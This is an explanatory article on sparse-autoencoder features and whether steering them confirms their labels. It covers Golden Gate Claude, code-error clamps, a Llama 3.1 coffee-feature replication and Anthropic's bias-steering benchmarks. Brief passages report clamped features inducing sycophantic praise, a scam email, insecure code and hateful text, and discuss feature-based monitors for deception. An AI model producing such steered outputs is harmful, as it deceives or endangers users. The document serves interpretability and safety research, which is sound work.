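# Does steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature confirm what the feature means?

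## Features, labels and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and each feature has an activation, a number for how strongly it is present on a given word. Researchers give features short labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", which other people then rely on. For example, someone auditing a model for deception might look up a feature labeled "deception" and watch when it activates.

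A label can be wrong, so researchers check it. One popular check is steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. If forcing the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature on makes the model talk about the bridge, the label looks right. The AI company Anthropic reported in May 2024 that its model Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge when this feature was forced on. How much such a result confirms depends on where the label came from and on what steering does to the model.

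### From residual stream to features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer has a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), which it updates from the first layer to the last. The path of this vector through the layers is called the residual stream (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at a middle layer carries the results of all the earlier blocks.

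An SAE takes this vector, $x$, at one chosen layer. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it has two halves:

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets negative (and in some versions weak) values to zero. Each entry of the result $a$ is one feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$.

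Training has to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most activations at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind the bridge demonstration, minimised the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second charges for every active feature. (The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could shrink its activations, lengthen its directions and escape the charge.) Their largest SAE had about 34 million features. In all three that they trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The rest is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and no feature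 accounts for it.

The autoencoder's training objective does not involve human concepts or the model's output, so any match between a feature and a concept people have a word for is found after training. Each feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights determine when it fires, and the decoder weights determine what it adds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats these as two operations, reading and writing, and allows that a feature may make sense to a human in only one of them. Labels usually come from the reading side, while steering acts on the writing side.

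### How researchers label a feature

The basic way to label a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most and describe what they have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but labeling millions takes a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) measured each feature's activations on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, then gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and asked it when the feature fires. Using only GPT-4's description, GPT-3.5 predicted the feature's activations on a sample of 640 tokens. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

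Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, reduced the cost of writing labels to about $200 per million features. They showed the labelling model 40 short examples per feature and scored the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In their "detection" test, a model given the label judges which whole passages activate the feature; in "fuzzing", it judges whether the right tokens inside a passage are highlighted. They also found that labels written from only the strongest examples are specific but miss the feature's weaker activations, while labels written from examples across the whole range can be too vague to be useful.

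Templeton and colleagues found the same gradient in the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activating passages from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label very well, while weak ones tended to occur on text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They had more trouble measuring whether the feature fires on all text that fits the label, because such text is hard to generate without bias.

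A description can score well and still be a poor guide to when a neuron fires. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 GPT-4 descriptions of single neurons in GPT-2 XL, all from the best-scoring 0.6%. The neurons fired on only 64% of the test strings that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the strings they fired on fitted the descriptions. The scores missed these errors mostly because they were based on five top-activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but not "2001", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random text seldom contains "2001", so the mistake almost never shows. The percentages don't carry over to SAE features, which tend to mix unrelated meanings less than neurons do, but the sampling problem does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*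 (2026) uses a harder test for this or a similar reason. Besides random inactive passages, the test includes passages where the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction does.

All these scores, easy or hard, concern the input texts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that labels made this way rest entirely on activations and are initially independent of any influence on the model's behaviour. Steering is supposed to fill that gap. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe the standard protocol as labelling a feature from its top-activating contexts, then validating the label by steering that single feature at a typical strength.

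### Two ways of steering

The first way is clamping. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the reconstruction and the error, $x = \hat{x} + e$, replace one feature's activation $a_i$ with a chosen value $v$, decode again, and add the old error back. They do this at every token and let the later layers run as usual. Since only one activation changes, the whole operation comes to

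$$x' = x + (v - a_i)\,d_i$$

The second way skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, $x' = x + c\,d_i$. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, applies the same formula to directions from other sources, such as the difference between average activations on texts with and without a concept.

In a toy example, the residual stream has three dimensions and the SAE has four features. The feature labeled "bridges" has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), "fog" has (0, 0, 1), "steel" has (0, 1, 0) and "ferries" has (1, 0, 0). On one token, the residual stream vector is $x$ = (1.3, 1.5, 2.2), and the encoder gives "bridges" and "fog" activations of 2 and the other features 0. With no decoder offset, the reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 2.0), and the error is (0.1, −0.1, 0.2).

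Suppose the highest activation of bridges on ordinary text is 5, and we clamp it to twice that, 10. The new reconstruction is (6, 8, 2), and adding the error back gives (6.1, 7.9, 2.2). Adding 10 times the bridge direction to the original vector instead gives (7.3, 9.5, 2.2). Clamping moved the vector by only 8 units along the bridge direction, compared with 10 for addition, because the feature was already active at 2. On a token where bridges is at zero, the two methods give the same result.

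The clamp left steel's activation unchanged but raised the second coordinate, which is steel's decoder direction, by 6.4. Any later block that responds to steel now receives a much larger input along that direction. An SAE with more features than dimensions can't keep all its decoder directions at right angles, so some spillover of this kind is unavoidable. The model's talk of bridges after the clamp could therefore come partly from neighbouring features.

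The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Templeton and colleagues typically clamped a feature's activation to between −10 and 10 times its maximum, and found that interesting results usually needed values outside the range observed in the SAE's training data. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, while steering changes it alone. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely. Paulo and colleagues warn that a strong enough intervention can determine the output regardless of the prompt, which makes its effect trivial to describe. When they score how well a description captures an intervention, they therefore compare only interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

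A smaller problem is that some set-ups, including the one Arad and colleagues describe, pass the steered reconstruction onwards without adding back the reconstruction error $e$. Comparing that run with the unmodified model then measures the combined effect of changing the feature and losing $e$. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the unsteered reconstruction as its baseline, so the two runs differ only in the steered feature.

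### Three claims in one label

Labelling a feature "chess" could mean at least three things. The *activation claim* is that the feature fires when the text concerns chess. The *effect claim* is that raising the feature moves the output towards chess, and lowering it moves the output away. The *use claim* is that the model uses the feature to handle chess on ordinary inputs, without steering.

The activation claim can be true while the effect and use claims are false. For example, our feature might fire on every account of a chess match while no later block responds to its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond consistently to something "and then have no function".

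A feature labeled "chess" might fire mostly on passages about patient planning, such as those about generals and surgeons, and rarely on passages about chess. Clamping it to ten times its maximum activation might still fill the output with bishops and pawns. The label would then correctly describe the feature's effect on the output but not the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues report a similar case in Google's Gemma 2 9B, where a feature makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

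The third case is harder to notice. The feature fires on chess, and steering it produces chess, but setting it to zero while the model answers a question about the Sicilian Defence doesn't change the answer. Perhaps other features carry the same information, or perhaps the feature's effect at natural strength is too small to matter. The first two claims hold, but the claim that the model uses the feature fails. How strongly a feature fires is also a poor guide to how much it matters. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between features' activations and the effect of removing them.

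The use claim can also hold without the effect claim. A feature might fire during chess games and help the model track which piece is under attack. Removing it would ruin the model's chess answers, but raising it in the middle of a soup recipe would produce no chess, because there is no board for it to work on. Hoang and colleagues studied a similar distinction between "value-like" features, which are tied to stable information such as which country a city is in, and "pointer-like" features, which support an operation such as copying on whatever the prompt supplies. They removed each feature in many contexts where it was active in Gemma-2-2B and compared the changes in the model's predictions. Few features of either kind pushed the output in a consistent direction, and the effects of pointer-like features mostly varied from context to context. They conclude that a feature can be interpretable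 and causally relevant without being a stable direction for steering.

The three claims need different tests. Reading texts tests the first, and steering tests the second. Testing the third requires changing the feature within the range of values it normally takes, on inputs where the feature is relevant to the model's task. Huang and colleagues did this for neurons, to distinguish concepts that a model only encodes from concepts it uses. They gave the model prompts of the form "The year after Y is", replaced one neuron's activation with the value it takes for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For the high-scoring descriptions they examined, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the concept to the output.

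The philosopher Timo Freiesleben makes a similar division in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He proposes that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The first, coactivation, is that the part activates on instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve common addition problems that it could solve before. He insists on the second condition because units in image classifiers that line up with a human concept often matter little. In one study he discusses, removing such units reduced performance on the class concerned by about 8% on average.

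Ronge and colleagues quote these conditions and adopt them as a working hypothesis for SAE features, but they drop "removing" from the second condition. They interpret that condition to mean that manipulating a feature must change the corresponding concept in the output. The effect claim is enough to satisfy this interpretation, whereas the addition example requires the use claim.

Much of the literature treats successful steering as evidence that a feature's label is correct. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it "would confirm" what one may consider the "ground truth" labels of features. Templeton and colleagues call their steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. Their argument is that they wrote the labels from contexts where a feature was active, then steered in contexts where it was inactive, and the output still agreed with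 the label. The procedure did not guarantee that agreement, so a label that was simply wrong should usually have failed.

Successful steering directly supports the effect claim, for the prompts and strengths tested. It supports the activation claim only indirectly, and this support is weaker the more often a mislabelled feature, or a direction with no label, would pass the same test. Supporting the use claim requires the further premise that the feature has the same effect at its ordinary strength, on inputs where the model activates it, as it does when an experimenter sets it to several times its maximum.

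## Golden Gate Claude and its replication on an open model

Templeton and colleagues published their features for Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024. They tried to establish two claims about each feature they examined. The first, specificity, is that the concept in the feature's label is reliably present in the text whenever the feature is active. The second, the effect claim, is that changing the feature's activation changes the output in a related way. They hoped that a label supported by both would capture what the feature responds to and what it does in the model.

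### The bridge feature before steering

The researchers started with four features that had simple labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated strong activations of all four as fitting their labels and weak activations as fitting less well. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand and offer several possible reasons for the decline. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mostly at low activations.

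A feature can be specific to the bridge and still not fire every time the bridge comes up. As a basic check, "Scaling Monosemanticity" took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every language shown, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also fired on a picture of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. A feature for the English word "bridge" would be unlikely to do either, so the label had good support before any steering.

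### The clamps

They then clamped features while the model answered prompts in its usual chat format. With the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, the unsteered model answered "Walk". With the transit infrastructure feature at 5 times its maximum, the model answered "Walk across the bridge".

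"Scaling Monosemanticity" prepared the code-error experiment more thoroughly. The feature fires on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a short Python function, and on the same bug in C and Scheme. It doesn't fire on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also fires on division by zero, invalid function arguments, array overflows and assertions such as 1==2.

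Templeton and colleagues gave the model a correct Python function that adds two numbers, followed by the call add(1, 2). With the code-error feature clamped to 3 times its maximum, the model made up an error message, according to which Python can't add two integers. They then used the version with the typo "rihgt", for which the unsteered model correctly predicts an error. With the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model ignored the bug and gave 3 as the result. When they added an extra Python prompt at the end, which invites a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with "right" spelled correctly. They call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt.

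The addition feature fires on the name of a function that adds, but not when the function of that name multiplies. It also fires on a function that only calls another function that adds. Asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the unsteered model answered 2. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments.

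Many of the other clamped features related to behaviour that developers try to prevent. Clamping an "unsafe code" feature to 5 times its maximum made the model write a C program that reserves one byte too few for a string and never frees the memory. Clamping a "sycophantic praise" feature to the same strength made it call a user an unmatched genius for claiming to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". With a "scam email" feature at 10 times its maximum, the model wrote an urgent request for $1,000,000, while the unsteered model refused to write a request for money. Clamping a feature for AI assistants to −2 times its maximum made the model describe itself as a person.

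That same week, Anthropic put a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up online for 24 hours, under the name Golden Gate Claude. It brought up the bridge in reply to most questions, including unrelated ones. According to Anthropic, it would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and would write a love story about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The company stressed that it had not instructed the model to play a bridge or retrained it on bridge texts, and called the clamp "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That description fits the intervention but not its effects, which extended to unrelated tasks such as writing a love story. Anthropic also wrote that finding and altering such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work.

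### Labels tested where the feature was silent

The main argument for taking these results as confirmation is that Templeton and colleagues wrote the labels from contexts where a feature was active, but steered with it in contexts where it was inactive.

The grocery question shows why it matters to steer in a context where the feature is inactive. The question doesn't mention bridges, and the unsteered model doesn't bring one up, so the bridge in the steered answer must come from the clamp. Turning up the bridge feature in the middle of a travel guide to San Francisco would have shown very little, because the model would probably have written about the bridge anyway.

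The text that activates a feature and the effect of steering with it could have differed, since the encoder and decoder weights are separate, but training gives a fairly mundane reason to expect them to agree. It fits each decoder direction to reproduce part of the residual stream on the tokens where the feature fires. The direction for a feature that fires on text about the Golden Gate Bridge is therefore part of the model's usual internal state when it processes such text. Adding that direction to the model's activations on another prompt moves the model towards the same state, where it tends to continue on the same subject.

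This explains why labels written from texts should often predict the effects of steering. A successful clamp is also evidence about which texts activate the feature. But it only shows that those texts share something the later layers respond to, which could be the bridge, the city of San Francisco, travel writing, or just the phrase "Golden Gate".

### Why the code-error result is better evidence

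In the published bridge experiments, the experimenters only turned the feature up, and the model then brought up the bridge on unrelated prompts. With the code error feature, they turned it up on working code and down on broken code. A rival label for that feature has to predict both an error message for the working code and a normal result for the broken code, which a label like "programming" does not do.

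The downward clamp also worked on an input that activates the feature without steering. The model was about to report the bug, and pushing the feature down stopped it. This result is evidence about the use claim, which the bridge demonstration can't test because the feature is normally inactive on its prompts.

The code prompts also have a single right answer, such as 3 for add(1, 2), whereas many outputs would count as being about a bridge. The addition clamp has the same advantage, because the model had to apply the wrong operation to the numbers in the prompt. But a single pair of numbers is weak evidence, especially since 3 also follows 1 and 2 in counting. A prompt that multiplies 7 by 5 would have been a better test.

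The main pair of results would also fit a feature that stands for "an error message comes next" and not for "this code contains an error". Turning that feature up would produce an error message, and turning it down would remove the message and leave 3 as the most likely output. The activating texts don't settle which label is right, because most of the listed bugs do lead to an error message. The retyped function is the best evidence against the "error message" label, because the model was writing new code and the misspelling still disappeared. But it is also the result that depends most on the exact prompt, and it isn't clear that the label "code error" predicts it either. A programmer who has noticed no bug has little reason to define the same function twice, so some information about the bug may have remained after the clamp.

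Clamping the feature to −5 times its maximum activation also does much more than switch it off. Setting it to zero would remove only its current activation, which is at most the maximum. The clamp removed that and subtracted a further five times the maximum, so it moved the residual stream at least six times as far. The encoder never produces negative activations, so no ordinary text puts the model in this state.

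Templeton and colleagues did set features to zero in a different experiment. They gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which it completes with "Sacramento". They removed the active features one at a time and measured how much this weakened "Sacramento" compared with "Albany", the most likely alternative. The five features with the largest effects had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features had the largest effects, and the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

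This is good evidence for the use claim, because it doesn't involve unnatural activations and the features matter only where their labels suggest they should. The researchers describe the example as "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the important features were less obviously related to the answer. They don't report a test like this for the bridge feature.

### Other labels that predict the same output

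Many features might make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues list the five that fire most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranks first, followed by one feature each for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases that involve "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The SAE also has features for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, whose decoder directions are close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

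The replies from the public demonstration are evidence against some of these rival interpretations. If the feature stood for bridges in general, we would expect the model to mention the Brooklyn Bridge now and then. If it stood for San Francisco landmarks, the model might suggest spending the $10 on Alcatraz. The replies Anthropic quotes all concern the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature could still stand for San Francisco landmarks, however, since a model steered strongly towards that category might well mention only the most famous one. Neither the announcement nor the paper includes a count of how often the clamped model mentioned other bridges or other parts of the city, which would have helped.

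The transit infrastructure result is weaker. That feature fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, yet the steered answer mentions only a bridge. Someone who saw the answer without the label would probably guess "bridges", or perhaps "crossing water". The answer fits the label, but it fits several narrower ones just as well.

In one case, features with different labels produced the same behaviour. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for it. Clamping a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it can't forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also made it answer truthfully. From the honest answer alone, we can't tell which label is right, or whether both features share some other property that makes the model correct itself.

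Strong clamps make rival labels harder to exclude. Suppose the bridge direction and the Alcatraz direction have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and both features have the same maximum. When the bridge feature fires at its maximum on ordinary text, it adds 0.3 maxima along the Alcatraz direction. At 10 times the maximum, it adds 3, which is more than Alcatraz itself ever contributes. The later layers then receive a strong push along every direction near the bridge, and the output reflects them all. (The 0.3 is made up for the example.)

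Strong clamps also don't show how the model normally behaves. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist text and condemnations of itself as a biased bot that should be eliminated. Nobody would have expected the self-criticism from the feature's label. They point out that the model wouldn't necessarily write such things in normal operation, and compare the clamp to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist.

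Finally, the researchers picked the first four features for their simple labels and say these aren't representative. The strength needed to get interesting behaviour varied between features. The researchers don't report how many features they clamped without getting the expected behaviour. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features much more interpretable, but that comparison was based on activations, not steering.

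They also ran a rough comparison with steering vectors. For seven features that had steered successfully, they computed a vector from the one or two example texts that had helped them find the feature. The vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features gave useful steering. This suggests that an arbitrary direction with some connection to the concept often isn't enough. But they chose the seven features because they had worked, so the vectors could at best match them. They did not try random directions.

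### Most of the bridge feature's activations are weak

A critic raised a different objection in a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. The critic argued that naming the bridge feature after its strongest examples is like naming water "the drowning liquid". Claude 3 Opus rated the median text where the feature is active as irrelevant to the bridge. The label fits only at very high activations, which the critic estimated by eye from the published graph to be less than 10% of the cases where the feature fires.

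The critic accepted that the clamps had worked and that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations. The objection concerns the activation claim, which matters most to people who want to use features as detectors. Suppose a developer shuts an AI system down whenever its "code error" feature fires. If most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with code errors, the developer will often shut the system down for no reason. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss some real errors. Someone who only wants to turn a feature up to 10 times its maximum doesn't have this problem.

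A commenter on the post replied that activations should count in proportion to their strength, because removing weak ones affects the model's predictions less. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on each of 10 tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on each of 90 tokens about other things. Only 10% of the tokens concern the bridge, but they account for about 69% of the total activation (100 of 145 units). Templeton and colleagues similarly write that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour and that very weak ones are probably not especially meaningful.

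The commenter also saw a risk that other computations in the model rely on the weak activations. If so, removing the code-error feature would damage abilities unrelated to errors. The commenter thought the code-error experiment was evidence against this and described it as removing the feature. But the experimenters clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum, and they published only the model's output on a short buggy function, which doesn't show what else the clamp changed.

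Steering at 10 times the maximum doesn't show what weak activations mean either. An activation at a tenth of the maximum is 100 times weaker than the clamp. In later layers, it might act as a faint trace of the bridge, act as noise, or combine with other features to represent something else. Golden Gate Claude would behave the same way in all three cases.

### A coffee feature in Llama 3.1

In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce these results outside Anthropic. Claude 3 Sonnet isn't open to outside researchers, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Their SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection that has one SAE with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels. Ronge and colleagues assumed that different language models develop similar features, so that results from Llama would also be evidence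 about Claude.

Their SAEs are about 1,000 times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and nobody had selected the labels for quality. Their steering strengths are coefficients on the feature's direction, while Anthropic's are multiples of the feature's maximum activation, so a strength of 5 here isn't comparable with Anthropic's 5. They generated 70 tokens at a time with a fixed random seed and show one completion for each setting. They present their findings as examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative study.

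They first looked for a feature as well-behaved as the Golden Gate Bridge feature and chose feature 9463 in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fires on "coffee" and "espresso" in English and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the same passage, but it misses some specialist words such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". To replicate the specificity test, they wrote four sentences for each of the four ratings, from quantum fluctuations (irrelevant) to a creamy cappuccino in a coffeehouse (a clean match). Both the highest and the average activation rose with each rating.

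The coffee feature also steered in both directions. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, and at a strength of 2 it wrote about black coffee. The prompt for the downward test described a part of the Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil and left its name blank. The unsteered model filled in "100% Arabica coffee". At a strength of −2, it wrote "100% natural" and described a generic product with vitamins and protein. This experiment has the same form as the code-error one, including a downward push on a prompt that calls for the concept. It also has the same problem of rival labels, because a feature for hot drinks would probably pass both tests.

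Several more abstract features also did what their labels suggested. With a feature for regret, mourning and sadness at a strength of 10, the best thing that ever happened to the narrator became "the day I lost my sight". A feature for lists at a strength of 15 turned a description of photosynthesis into a lettered list of pigments. All these features came from layers 16 to 19. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers, tended to cause chaotic output in early ones and had little effect in late ones, although this is a judgement from reading the outputs, not a measurement.

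### Wrong labels that passed a steering test

One feature in layer 18 is labeled as representing the word "Morocco" and related concepts. Ronge and colleagues gave the model the prompt "A country in North Africa is called". The unsteered model answered Algeria. With the feature at a strength of 10, it answered Morocco and went on to describe the country's capital and languages.

The feature also fires on "morning", "morsel" and "morals", although the label would look correct from this result alone. When they steered with it at a strength of 15 on the prompt "My day starts", the model repeated "morning" and never mentioned Morocco. They conclude that the feature stands for the string "mor". On the North Africa prompt, the labels "Morocco" and "mor" predict the same output, because Morocco is the obvious North African country that starts with those letters.

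A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" fires on "coff", including in "coffin". Given a sentence about a funeral where five people lower something into the ground, the unsteered model wrote "coffin". At a steering strength of −20 it wrote "casket", so steering suppressed the word without changing what the sentence was about. Similarly, a feature labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on exposure in photography. At −10, the model avoided the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings and wrote about how a picture looks.

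Steering exposed these mistakes only because the researchers already knew from the activations what to look for. Without first seeing the feature activate on "coffin", they would have had no reason to test a coffee label with a prompt about a funeral. A more natural test would use a prompt about breakfast, where suppressing the "coff" feature would presumably remove mentions of coffee and so seem to support the label.

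Labels can also omit the context a feature depends on. One feature in layer 18 is labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it doesn't fire on "coffee" by itself. It fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". Other features fire most strongly on the marker that opens every text. One of these is labeled as monetary values and financial information, and its activation on the marker was 156, far above its values on ordinary words. Steering with this feature still produced output that fitted its label, although the model was somewhat more erratic. The label therefore seems to describe the feature's effect, even though the feature's strongest activations have nothing to do with money.

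### Features that could not be told apart

Steering is even less informative when several features share a subject. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of the same text and had different effects when steered.

Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee. To test whether the labels distinguished the features, the researchers chose ten terms to suit each one, such as "Merlot" and "Espresso" for the drinks feature, or "Barista" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for the café feature. They measured how strongly all five features fired on each set of terms, then rescaled the results and added them up. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have the highest total on its own terms.

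| Feature | Terms for drinks | Terms for coffee | Terms for coffee experiences | Terms for cafés | Terms for coffee's cultural significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.5 | 4.16 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
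| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

Only the general coffee feature and the café feature ranked first of the five on the terms chosen to match them. The drinks feature ranked fourth on drinks terms, probably because the terms were single words and couldn't include a phrase like "cup of". Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels are no use for telling these features apart. This is a little too strong for the café feature, whose highest total was on café terms. The test is also small, and its results depend on which terms they chose.

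The same difficulty probably affects the Golden Gate Bridge feature. One San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest SAE corresponds to eleven finer ones in its largest. If clamping any one of several of these made the model talk about the city, getting that result from one feature would show that it belongs to the group, but not which of the eleven labels fits it.

### Small changes in strength

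Some of the Llama features produced the expected output only at certain strengths. Ronge and colleagues steered a tennis feature on the prompt "My favorite sport is". The unsteered model chose baseball. At a strength of 1 it chose soccer and mentioned basketball, and it did not name tennis until the strength reached 2. A feature labeled as the effects of coffee on health changed the model's favorite drink from a margarita to coffee at a strength of 5. At 6 and 8, the model first answered with a cup of hot tea and mentioned coffee only afterwards, and at 8 its grammar began to break down.

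The useful range of strengths also varied between features, and some coffee features had no visible influence below a strength of 10. Researchers therefore have to search for a strength that works, and if they stop as soon as the output matches the label, they will miss the soccer and tea outputs. Anthropic's later evaluation of 29 features also found a limited range of usable strengths.

Steering with a feature labeled as pigeons and airborne topics did not make the model name a pigeon. Asked for an example of a bird, the unsteered model named the hummingbird, and at strengths of 2, 5 and 10 it named the American robin. The label has some support, since the feature fires on "Racing Pigeon" and a robin fits the airborne part. But the prompt already asked for a bird, and there was only one completion per setting, so almost any disturbance might have replaced the hummingbird with another common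 species. The researchers did not steer the model equally far along a random direction, so we can't tell whether the robin had anything to do with the pigeon feature in particular.

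## Steering 29 social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The clamps on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B mostly produced single completions, which the researchers then read and judged. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) used benchmarks instead. Esin Durmus and colleagues chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each one, and ran the steered model through the same set of benchmarks. They asked whether steering changes scores reliably, whether it damages the model, and whether the texts that activate a feature are enough to predict what steering with it will do.

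### The features and the tests

The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists all 29 features, with labels ranging from "Gender bias awareness" and "Pro-life, anti-abortion" to "Asian food, cuisine, ingredients, restaurants". Most labels name a topic. One is purely a claim about activation, that the feature fires for the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers. Another, "Feature for increasing harmlessness", is a claim about the feature's effect.

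The researchers measured bias with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which covers nine kinds of social bias, including gender, age and disability. Many of its multiple-choice questions describe people from different social groups without giving enough information to settle the answer. The right choice is then that we can't tell, and a model that picks the stereotyped person scores as biased. For politics, they used questions about abortion and immigration that a language model had written. They also ran MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge, to check whether the model still worked.

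They varied the steering strength (the "steering factor") from −20 to 20. They refer readers to "Scaling Monosemanticity" for details, so a factor of 5 probably means five times the feature's maximum activation. For each question, they sampled 10 answers and used each option's share of the answers as its probability.

### The range from −5 to 5

MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features, and PubMedQA gave a similar result. They call this range the "sweet spot" and ran their bias tests only within it, because once a model no longer works, a change in its answers reveals little about the feature.

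One of their examples shows what happens outside the range. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". With the gender bias awareness feature at a factor of 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and added that most nurses have historically been women but many are men. At a factor of 12, it dropped the nurse and wrote about women in elementary school teaching, in increasingly broken English.

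If the units are the same, the original experiment, which clamped the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation, was well outside this range. The demonstration still stands, but a model steered that strongly would probably have scored poorly on a capability test.

### Results that fit the labels

Anthropic reports that the anti-abortion feature raised anti-abortion answers "by 50%". From a 20% baseline, for example, this could mean a rise to 30% or to 70%. Anthropic gives its political results in percentage points. It describes the left-wing feature's reduction of anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly 0% as a decrease of 25%, although the relative decrease is almost 100%.

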